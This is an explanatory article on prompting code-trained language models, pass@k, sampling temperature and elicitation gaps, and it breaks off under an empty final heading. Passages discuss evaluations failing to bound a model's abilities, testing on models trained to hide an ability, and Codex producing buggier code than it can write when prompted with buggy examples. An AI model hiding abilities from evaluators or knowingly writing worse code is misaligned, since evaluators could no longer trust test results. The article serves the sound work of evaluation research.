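# Prompting code-trained language models, and how a low score can understate what a model can do

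## How a model trained on code can be used through a prompt alone

A language model is a program that continues text. People use it by choosing the text it continues, called the prompt. If the model was trained on a large amount of source code, the continuation can be a working program, and people can get it without changing the model.

Researchers test code-trained models by giving them programming problems and counting how many they solve. That count depends partly on the model and partly on how the testers word the prompt, how many attempts they allow, and whether they let the model run its code and see the errors. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

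### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole file of L tokens is the product of these single steps:

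P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor gives the probability of a token based only on the tokens before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes the resulting training signal as "intrinsically directional". The model learns to predict later text from earlier text, and learns the reverse only if some of the training text presents the same material in the opposite order.

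Using the model follows the same procedure as training, except that the weights don't change. Software feeds in the prompt, picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The model answers a question when an answer is the likely continuation of the prompt, as it has no separate mechanism for answering questions.

### Why a description works as a prompt

In 2021 OpenAI built Codex, one of the first large models made specifically for code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe the work in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They further trained OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A Python function starts with a signature, which gives its name and inputs. The next part is often a docstring, which describes in plain language what the function does. The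 body comes last and contains the code that does it.

Because the docstring comes before the body, a model predicting the body token by token will do better if its weights capture how descriptions relate to programs. If a docstring mentions the longest string in a list, for example, some tokens become more likely in the body and others less likely. The model therefore learns to turn descriptions into programs by predicting ordinary files, without anyone labelling them. A prompt containing a signature and a docstring gets the model to use this skill.

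One of the easier problems in HumanEval, the test that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, looks like this (the original has a second, longer example in the docstring):

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
```

Codex continued it with one line:

```python
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The prompt is the beginning of an unfinished file and contains no request. Correct code is the most plausible continuation. The largest version of Codex wrote a function body that passed the unit tests (small programs that check the output for given inputs) in about nine out of ten samples.

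The model would not stop after that line on its own, though. Files usually contain more than one function, so after finishing one, the model would probably write another. Even this simplest way of using a model therefore needs software designed to end the output in the right place. Chen and colleagues cut the output off as soon as a new line began with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. Python indents the body of a function, so any of these at the left margin means that the body has ended.

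Later work supports the idea that models learn how descriptions relate to code by seeing them side by side. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) reports that the density of comments in training code significantly affects a model's performance on later tasks. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found the best bug-fixing results when both the training and test code included comments. It also found that models trained for bug-fixing on code without comments still fixed more bugs when the test code included them, perhaps because their original training had covered plenty of commented code.

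Models can learn to write code from web pages that explain it, as well as from GitHub files. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues tested Google models whose training data did not specifically include source files but did include tutorials and question-and-answer pages that mix code with explanations. Such pages supplied 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion training tokens, or about 0.7 percent. The models could still write short Python programs after few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples.

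### The direction that prompting did not reach

If the order of the training text matters this much, a prompt that runs against that order should work poorly. Chen and colleagues briefly mention such a case. They note that Codex writes code from docstrings because code typically follows a docstring, but that it was not easy to induce Codex to write a docstring for given code. In a typical file, a finished function is followed by the next function rather than a description of the last one, which is also why the stop sequences were necessary.

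They give no figures for those failed attempts, so the remark is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. Their next experiment is more informative. They took training problems collected for another purpose, put the signature and solution first and the docstring last, and trained a model called Codex-D on them. Then they graded 1,640 of its docstrings by hand. About 20% were correct, against 32% for a related model that wrote code from docstrings under the same sampling settings. The same kind of network could therefore write docstrings from code once its training text put the code first. However, training can add an ability as well as uncover one, so Codex-D does not show whether plain Codex already had the skill.

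InCoder, a model built mainly at Facebook's AI laboratory, comes closer to a test of prompting alone. In *InCoder*, Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2022) moved random stretches of their training files to the end, leaving a marker at each gap. The model still predicted tokens from left to right, but the missing piece, sometimes a docstring, now regularly came after the code. Without being trained specifically to write docstrings, it scored 18.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written reference. Models that other teams had trained on about 250,000 examples of the task scored between 18.14 and 20.36. InCoder scored 16.05 when given only the function's signature, although that comparison mostly shows that reading a function helps in describing it. Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) used a similar reordering for several of its models and names docstrings as one application.

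Research on plain facts has found a related failure called the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is the father of B" often cannot name A when asked about B. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text about invented families so that they controlled every sentence. In the best settings, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions that required working out "son" from "father", as long as the names appeared in the same order as in the training text. Accuracy fell sharply when the question reversed that order. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned what the words mean and that left-to-right order caused most of the failures. Training on both orders reduced these failures.

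It is less clear how far this kind of remedy reaches. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that a model answers reversed questions correctly only if training required it to predict the missing name, and that it then seems to store the two directions as separate entries. The parallel with docstrings is loose, because the model in the family experiments must recall a fact from its weights, whereas a model asked to describe a function has the function in its prompt. But in both cases, a tester who tried only one direction would have misjudged what the model had learned in training.

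### Two meanings of fine-tuning

Codex is a fine-tuned model, but it can still be used through a prompt alone. "Fine-tuning" can refer to two different steps: training a language model further on code, which produced Codex, and training the resulting model further on a particular task, which prompting doesn't require.

To make Codex, Chen and colleagues continued GPT's next-token training on 100 billion tokens of raw code. The files included scripts, configuration files and much else that didn't resemble a test question. This step, called fine-tuning, was in effect more pre-training. It was so large that starting from GPT gave no better result than starting from an untrained network, though training converged faster.

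They then made a second model, Codex-S, by training Codex on problems like those in the test. They gathered about 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview-practice sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, discarded those that Codex could not solve in 100 tries, and put the rest in the format of HumanEval. Codex-S scored higher than Codex because of this training. Austin and colleagues also trained models for the tested task, and gained about ten percentage points at most model sizes with only 374 examples. The term "fine-tuning" on its own usually means this second step, which a prompt-only test leaves out.

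According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training on a huge body of text produces only a "base model". Developers then post-train it, partly on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. For code, an automatic check can decide which outputs are good. Developers also train current models to follow instructions and to use tools such as a command line. Anyone who wants a docstring from one of these models can ask for it, because the model has learned to continue a request by fulfilling it. For current models, "without fine-tuning" therefore means that the testers did not train the model for the task at hand, rather than that the model is fresh from raw text.

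### Scores, abilities and the gap between them

A score is what a model achieved on a particular test under a particular prompting regime. The regime is everything the testers fixed around the model: the prompt's wording, any examples in it, the number of attempts, the tools, the feedback, the memory and the token limit. Much of this is part of the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory.

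An ability is, roughly, what the model can do under some regime, including regimes that nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues gave a similar formal definition that includes latent skills. Elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, including better prompts, access to a Python interpreter and choosing the best of several answers, and estimates that the benefit could equal that of five to twenty times more training compute.

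The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one regime and the best score that any reasonable effort could get from the same model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Better scaffolds often allow more computation per problem, and they tend to build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and for writing test cases. The gap for the simple scaffold was at least 29 percentage points, since 62.2% is only the best published result. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that this is one model on one benchmark, and that researchers name the gap more often than they measure it under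 controlled conditions.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

One success under one regime is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, even if it failed under many others. A failure shows only that the model did not solve the problem under that regime, and it might still solve it under a regime the testers did not try.

Even under a single regime, a run of failures can mislead. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters, and each sample from the largest Codex had a probability of 0.005 of being correct. The chance that 100 independent samples all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so a tester who stopped after 100 attempts would probably record the task as unsolved, even though the model solves it about once in 200 tries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a formal version of this argument for safety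 tests. If a behavior is rare enough, testers cannot certify its absence with any feasible number of clean runs, but a more sensitive way of detecting it would help.

A success also needs careful interpretation. The answer may have been in the training data, which is why Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand. A scaffold full of hints may also have contributed, in which case the success belongs to the model and scaffold together. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), there is no accepted way to tell whether a scaffold reveals an ability the model already had or supplies one it lacked. One success in 200 tries is also not much use to someone who needs the function today.

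Sources disagree about how much a model's failure on a test can prove. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible result. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure whose result is meant to be an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. It treats whether the bound holds as a messy empirical question that depends on how hard the testers tried and on what happened in other cases when somebody tried harder.

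## Codex and Google's models in 2021: one attempt, many attempts and a few examples

In the summer of 2021, OpenAI and Google each published a large study of models that write code. Both teams varied the number of attempts, the examples in the prompt and the training, and scores changed a lot even when the model stayed the same.

Models now score much higher on HumanEval than they did in 2021. The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters (or weights), solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports 76.5% for an open base model with 8 billion parameters. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists one-attempt scores of about 95% to 97% for the leading models of early 2026. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated once the best models score near its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell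 them apart, and they name HumanEval as an example.

### HumanEval with one attempt and with a hundred

HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, because many different programs can do the same job. When they computed BLEU for Codex's answers, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

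With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved 0%, GPT-J solved about 11%, and the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about 8% of its training text was GitHub code. A Codex with only 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, slightly more than GPT-J.

GPT-3 had some ability to write code, but HumanEval was too hard for it, so it scored zero. OpenAI built Codex partly because GPT-3 could already write simple programs from docstrings, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. Extra attempts would probably not have raised its score much, since the GPT models that Chen and colleagues compared with other open models stayed near 0% even with 100 attempts.

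The largest version of Codex, by contrast, solved 46.8% of the problems when a problem counted as solved if any of 10 samples was correct, and about 70% with 100 samples (the abstract gives 70.2%, the detailed results 72.3%). The 300-million-parameter version solved 36.3% with 100 samples, which was more than the largest version, forty times its size, solved with one. Anyone comparing those two scores without knowing the number of samples would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

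### The pass@k formula

The obvious way to measure success over k attempts is to draw k programs for each problem and see whether any of them passes. This gives the right answer on average, but it's noisy, because a single lucky or unlucky draw decides each problem. Chen and colleagues instead drew more programs than they needed and calculated what would happen in every possible selection of k:

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

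Here n is the number of programs sampled for a problem (200 in the paper's tests), c is the number of those that passed, and k is the number of attempts allowed. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all failed. C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is therefore the share of selections with no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. If fewer than k programs failed, every selection must contain a success and the result is 1.

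Suppose that a model writes five programs, one of which passes, and we want to estimate its chance of success with two attempts. Four of the ten possible pairs include the passing program, so the estimate is 0.4. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)² instead gives 0.36. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average because it treats the attempts as draws with replacement, as if the model could hand in the same failed program twice. Chen and colleagues found that this bias did not quite disappear even when the number of programs written was more than five times the number of attempts being estimated.

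They also proved that their own formula has no such bias. If each sample passes with probability p, independently of the others, the expected value of the bracket is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the true chance of at least one success in k tries. The proof depends on this independence. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases as n, since several tests of one program are not several attempts at writing it.

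An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single problem. If p is 0.005, the true pass@100 is 39%, but there is a 37% chance that none of 200 samples passes, and the formula then gives zero. If exactly one passes, it gives 50%. Averaging over 164 problems removes much of this noise, but a claim that a model can't solve one particular problem is still subject to it.

### What a hundred attempts do to easy and hard problems

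Three of the HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues print show where the extra successes come from. A single sample from the largest Codex passes with probability 0.9 on the list-incrementing problem and 0.005 on the letter-unscrambling one. A problem of middling difficulty, with a probability of 0.17, asks for the sum of the odd numbers that stand in even positions. Applying 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives:

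| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Undo the letter scrambling | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Most of the improvement from one attempt to ten comes from the middle problem. From ten to a hundred, the middle problem still gains about 16 percentage points, but the hardest problem gains about 34.

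The real scores suggest that HumanEval as a whole was just as uneven. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts, but it solved 46.8%. So the one-attempt score was an average over some problems that Codex usually got right and many that it almost never did, not its chance of solving any given problem.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues made artificial problems by chaining simple instructions, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional instruction cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. When success is rare, making a hundred attempts instead of one multiplies the chance of at least one success by nearly a hundred, which would make up for about four to seven extra instructions. The gain is real, but a programmer who can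 follow two such instructions can usually follow ten, and Codex could not.

### Why the best temperature rises with the number of attempts

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens over unlikely ones. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature T uses the probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

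To see why, suppose that a solution depends on one choice between two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the likelier token is right, a temperature of 0.2 raises the chance of choosing it to 99.9%, while 0.8 raises it only to 85%. With one attempt, the low temperature is clearly better. If the rarer token is right, the low temperature cuts its chance to about 0.1%, and even 100 attempts would succeed less than 10% of the time. At 0.8 the rarer token keeps a 15% chance and 100 attempts are almost certain to include it. Low temperature therefore suits a tester who gets one try, and high temperature one who can afford mostly bad tries in exchange for variety. (Codex's software also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which in this example would have removed the rarer token entirely at the low setting.)

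A tester who took 100 samples at the temperature that works best for a single sample would get many near-copies of the same program. The resulting pass@100 would understate what the model can do, even though the tester could reasonably think the test was thorough.

### What task fine-tuning added

Codex-S, the version of Codex trained further on problems like those in the test, solved 37.7% of the test problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. Across model sizes, it outscored plain Codex by an average of 6.5 percentage points with one attempt and 15.1 with 100. The largest model gained less than 15.1 points with 100 attempts, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

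Chen and colleagues had expected a gain because so much of the code on GitHub looks nothing like a short, self-contained function. On that view, the model partly learned from the training what kind of text the testers wanted, which a better prompt might also have conveyed. But the rise in pass@100 suggests that the training also helped the model find some solutions that plain Codex would rarely or never have produced. The two effects are hard to separate using these scores, but changing the number of attempts mattered far more than changing the weights. Plain Codex with 100 attempts solved nearly twice as many problems as Codex-S with one.

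*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise a model's score on one attempt while lowering its score on 256. The model may become more reliable on problems it could already solve but lose solutions it used to find occasionally.

### APPS: one example, and tests that anyone could run

APPS, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a harder collection of 10,000 programming problems, split evenly between training and testing. Most require a complete program that reads input and prints output, rather than a single function. Because this format was unfamiliar to Codex, Chen and colleagues added one example input and its output from the problem's description to each prompt. This showed the expected format without giving a solution.

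The descriptions in APPS include three such examples, and these can serve as public tests. The team sampled 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the three public tests, and then measured how often one of the survivors also passed the hidden tests:

| Share of problems solved | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuned on APPS, 1 attempt | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% |
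| Codex, 1 attempt | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Codex, any of 100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| Codex, any of 1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| Codex, 1 program after filtering 1,000 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |

On introductory problems, Codex with a formatting hint matched a GPT-Neo model that had been trained on the task, but it did worse on the interview problems. The comparison is imprecise because Codex was more than four times as large and had seen far more code. There is no score for Codex without the hint, so these results don't show how much the hint contributed.

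The filtering result is stronger because the model and prompt stayed the same. The score on introductory problems rose from 4.1% to 22.8%, close to the 25.0% that a perfect choice among the 1,000 programs would have achieved. Single attempts would have scored slightly higher at a temperature below the 0.6 the team used throughout, but not by enough to account for a fivefold increase.

The time limit also affected the score. Programs had three seconds to run, and some failed only because they were too slow. Counting those as correct would have raised the filtered interview score from 2.6% to 5.8%. Whether slow programs should count depends on what the test is for, but the lower score understates how often Codex found a correct method.

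### Google's models and the examples in the prompt

The Google study by Austin and colleagues covered models from 244 million to 137 billion parameters. Its main benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), has 974 tasks meant for entry-level programmers. For each task, the model saw a few solved examples of other tasks, followed by a short description of the new task and three tests.

Google's largest model solved 59.6% of the tasks with this kind of few-shot prompt. That doesn't show it was better than Codex, which scored 28.8%, because the two teams used different problems and Austin and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of 80 samples passed. Only about 17% of the individual samples passed.

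Scores also varied with the choice of solved examples, even among examples of the same kind of task from the same collection. The 59.6% came from what the team called a "well-designed prompt", and a worse choice of examples would have lowered the same model's score. Codex also wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples.

On MBPP, fine-tuning added only the roughly ten points already mentioned, so few-shot prompting had brought out most of what the trained models could do. On MathQA-Python, a set of 23,914 mathematical word problems to be answered with short programs, the largest model solved about a third of the problems after few-shot prompting but 81.2% after fine-tuning. (The 83.8% in the study's abstract is for a version of the task that uses a simpler, purpose-built language instead of Python.) The MathQA training set was about fifty times larger than MBPP's, and a model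 that sees 19,000 similar problems can learn patterns specific to the dataset as well as the mathematics. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from new learning, and a tester who had only the few-shot score could not have known how large the gap was.

Austin and colleagues also had people read the model's failed programs and reply in ordinary language, without writing the code. Up to four such replies raised the share of problems solved from about 30% to over 65%, so the model could evidently use corrections it had not come up with itself. This is weaker evidence about the model alone than the other results, because a person who sees what went wrong can pass on part of the solution. Later researchers automatically fed back error messages, which reveal less of the solution.

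The models were generally unable to predict a program's output for a given input, and none of the team's changes fixed this, including fine-tuning on that very task. They could often write a function whose output they could not predict. Failure after both prompting and fine-tuning is better evidence of a missing ability than failure after prompting alone, but the models still had to state the output at once, without working through the program step by step.

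### Ability, luck and the oracle

In most of the striking results from 2021, a problem counts as solved if any one of many generated programs passes its tests. Chen and colleagues themselves noted that pass@k describes a model whose best sample is "picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". Someone using Codex to complete a line of code has no such oracle and wants a single correct suggestion.

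They therefore tried to choose among 100 samples without running any tests. The best method was to pick the program with the highest average log-probability per token. Codex-S solved 44.5% of HumanEval this way, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% with the oracle. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than picking at random. Another method used Codex-D, the docstring-writing model, to score each program by how likely the original docstring was given that program. This beat random choice but not the average log-probability.

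*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap, defined as pass@k minus the success rate after a real method of selection. For Codex-S, the gap was 33 percentage points. In about a third of the problems, the model had written a correct program, but a selection method available to an ordinary user did not pick it.

Generating more samples can even make results worse if the selection method uses the wrong criterion. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) had two current models write several programs for each problem and chose among them with a tool that ranks code mainly by its quality. As the number of samples grew, the chosen programs passed fewer of the hidden tests. This is unsurprising, since the ranker was not built to judge correctness, but it shows that a user who draws more samples will not necessarily achieve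 the pass@k rate.

The APPS results weaken this objection. Three public examples were enough to recover most of the oracle's advantage on introductory problems, and programmers often have a few examples or tests to hand. For them, a high pass@k is close to a practical result. The objection is strongest where nobody can easily check an answer.

A separate concern, which *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) raises, is that pass@k gives a lucky guess the same credit as sound reasoning. The paper concerns mathematics, where the answer may be a single number that 64 guesses could well include. It examines a stricter measure, in which an AI judge must also approve the reasoning, and finds that this changes current models' scores by almost nothing. A larger token budget, by contrast, changed the 64-attempt score by more than fifty points.

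Guessing a whole program is much harder than guessing a number. The GPT models trained on little code stayed near zero even with a hundred attempts, which suggests that this many attempts isn't enough to find a correct program by chance. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) defends pass@k on similar grounds, as a test of whether any of the outputs a model is likely to produce contains a correct line of reasoning.

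That argument depends on how well the unit tests catch wrong programs, because every additional attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass. If 1% of a model's samples were wrong programs that happened to pass, the tests would mark the problem as solved within 100 attempts 63% of the time, even if the model never wrote a correct program. Chen and colleagues print several samples for a problem about prime numbers that are wrong because they treat 1 as prime, and a test suite that tried only larger numbers would have accepted some of them. Austin and colleagues found programs that passed because the tests were weak, and others that returned the expected outputs, which the model could read in its prompt. A later version of the OpenAI test, HumanEval+, adds about 764 test cases per problem to catch such false passes, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

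Some testers now report the chance that every attempt succeeds, as well as pass@k, the chance that at least one does. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on code for engineering simulations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote a correct function 78.8% of the time. In three attempts, it succeeded at least once on 90.6% of tasks and all three times on 65.9%. Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded at least once on fewer tasks (87.6%) but all three times on more (71.8%). Which model is better at this work therefore depends on whether someone will check the attempts and discard the failures.

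## What the prompt contains: buggy examples, instructions and prompting techniques

Bad code in a prompt can lower a model's score. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing three functions with subtle mistakes before each problem. Codex wrote worse code than it did after three correct functions, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

### The experiment with buggy examples

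The team used 158 HumanEval problems and, for 30 of them, wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Programs with such bugs often run without raising an error but return wrong answers. One of the buggy functions should list the planets between two given planets, but returns an empty result if the first planet is farther from the Sun than the second.

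Codex models of various sizes attempted all 158 problems with no examples in the prompt, with three correct solutions to other problems, and with three buggy ones. A fourth version kept the buggy solutions but added a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The temperature was 0.2 throughout.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The comment narrowed this gap slightly, and larger models showed a wider gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones, so even the usual HumanEval prompt, which contains only the problem, understated what the model could do. The paper plots these results without stating the figures, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

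### Why mistakes lead to more mistakes

Codex learned to predict GitHub files. The code in a file tends to be of similar quality throughout, since the same people usually wrote it, so a bug in one function is evidence that the next will have a bug too. A model that predicts text well uses that evidence, which makes it more likely to write buggy code after buggy code, even when correct code would be more useful.

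Suppose, for example, that half of all files come from careful programmers, who get 95% of their functions right, and half from careless ones, who get 50% right. For a perfect predictor, the chance that the next function is correct would be:

P(correct | earlier code) = 0.95 × P(careful | earlier code) + 0.5 × P(careless | earlier code)

With no earlier code, the chance that the next function is correct is 72.5%. After three correct functions, the programmer is probably careful, so the chance rises to 89%. After three buggy functions, the programmer is almost certainly careless, so it falls to 50%. The predictor's programming ability is the same in all three cases.

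A low sampling temperature can magnify the effect of buggy examples. If there are only two possible tokens, and buggy examples lower the probability of the right one from 60% to 40% at temperature 1, they lower it from 88% to 12% at temperature 0.2.

The same reasoning may explain why larger models had a wider gap. A small model that can't tell an off-by-one error from correct code can't adjust to it. It also solves few problems after any prompt, which leaves little room for a gap. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, reports a similar pattern when the HumanEval problems followed 14 conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. Smaller models did worse with this prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Larger models seem better at picking up what kind of text a prompt implies, which can raise or lower their scores.

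The comment asking for correct code probably had little effect because Codex had no special training in following instructions and treated it like any other line in a buggy file. Bugs can also come from the training data rather than the prompt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 reproduced a project's original bug when completing the project's code.

### Misaligned or incompetent

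Chen and colleagues used the experiment to distinguish failure from incompetence, where a model can't do the task, from failure due to misalignment, where it can but does something else. They expected this kind of misalignment to persist or get worse as models grew.

They call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. Any of the following is enough to establish this:

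- A better prompt gets the model to do the task.
- Fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used gets the model to do it.
- Changes to the model's internals ("model surgery"), or another technique that draws on latent abilities rather than adding new ones, get the model to do it.
- The model is capable of a second task that it could not do without being able to do the first.

Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and it is capable of both producing the preferred output and distinguishing when users want each. They add that it is unclear how far a model like Codex can be said to intend anything, so they defined misalignment in terms of things they could measure.

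The correct examples showed that Codex could write code with fewer bugs. But the team assumed, without testing it, that Codex could tell when users wanted correct code, because they thought it would be easy to fine-tune the model to detect the instruction. Their conclusion that Codex was misaligned depends on this assumption.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also discusses whether the buggy examples confused Codex, as any unusual input might. If so, Codex could write good code after good examples but not after buggy ones. The paper considers this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar mistakes. Testing Codex with unusual but correct examples would have been a useful control.

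Chen and colleagues also asked Codex models to create encryption keys. The models often chose clearly insecure settings, and larger models were not reliably better. They took this as a sign of misalignment, reasoning that larger models should do better if the problem were incompetence. This result is weaker evidence than the buggy-prompt experiment, because all the models may have lacked the relevant knowledge.

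### When a technique adds an ability

The definition of capability works well for the correct examples because they solved other problems, so they could not have given Codex the answer to the one it was working on. A prompt that included the answer, though, would make any model that can copy text "capable" of the task. The definition excludes techniques that add abilities but does not include a way to recognise them.

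The amount of fine-tuning data doesn't reliably show whether a model already had an ability, either. One percent of Codex's 100 billion training tokens is a billion tokens, the length of several thousand textbooks, which could easily teach a model something new. Under the definition, Google's largest model could also count as having always been capable of the MathQA score it reached only after fine-tuning.

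Inferring one ability from another requires knowing what the second task demands. Google's models, for example, could often write a function but not work out what it would return.

It is more useful to ask how much of the answer a technique gives the model. Correct solutions to unrelated problems provide almost none of it, while the solution to a nearly identical problem may provide almost all of it. For cases in between, testers can try the technique on a model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the technique is probably supplying the answer. Testers can check a technique more directly on models trained to hide an ability, because the ability is already known to be there.

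### Prompting techniques on newer models

This matters when a change of prompt produces a large gain. Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, compared 14 prompting techniques on 10 software tasks, with a plain instruction as the baseline. They wrote ten wordings for each technique and used roughly 380 to 390 problems per task. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all released around the start of 2025. These are some of the average scores across the four models:

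| Task | Measure | Plain instruction | Best technique | Worst technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test assertions | BLEU | 25.2 | 65.4 | 0.9 |
| Translating code | CodeBLEU | 30.2 | 42.1 | 13.4 |
| Detecting defects | Accuracy | 66.2 | 73.7 | 59.9 |
| Writing code | CodeBLEU | 23.2 | 24.4 | 13.5 |
| Fixing bugs | CodeBLEU | 36.3 | 36.0 | 16.5 |

The largest gain, 40 BLEU points, came on assertions, the lines in a unit test that check a result. The best technique searched the dataset for the solved examples most similar to the problem and put them in the prompt. Similar problems probably have similar assertions, so much of the gain could have come from copying the examples rather than from an ability that the plain instruction had failed to bring out.

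On average, no technique beat the plain instruction at bug fixing. CodeBLEU also compares code structure, but like BLEU it does not check whether the code works, so a technique could have fixed more bugs without scoring higher.

The scoring may also partly explain some of the very low scores. The team's software looked for the answer between special markers and, if the model had left them out, scored the whole response. A correct assertion within a page of reasoning would then score close to zero.

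The gains could require many tokens and a lot of time. The best technique for writing code added 1.3 points by asking for several answers and then having the model pick the most consistent one. Santana Junior and colleagues report that efficient techniques saved an average of about 10,700 tokens and nearly four minutes per prompt on that task. Giving the model a role, such as code reviewer, used few tokens and was often the best technique for o3-mini.

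Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, used unit tests instead. They compared older and newer models from three families on 195 Python functions from real projects. Adding two examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from about 42% to 46%, but GPT-4o's only from about 42% to 44%. The newer Mistral model still gained almost five points from examples. GPT-4o reached about 46% with a prompt that combined correct examples with wrong explanations labelled as wrong. Bad examples therefore need not do harm if the prompt clearly labels them as bad.

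These differences are small. Rudyk and colleagues scored GPT-4o at 42% with plain prompts, while the study they partly replicated had scored it at 47.7% on the same problems with the same prompts. That unexplained gap between the two teams' results is larger than the effect of adding examples.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help GPT-4o, and *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) found that it could lower the coding scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The paper suggests that training had already made these models good at writing code directly, so asking them to reason first adds a step where the answer can go wrong.

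### Bad code around newer models

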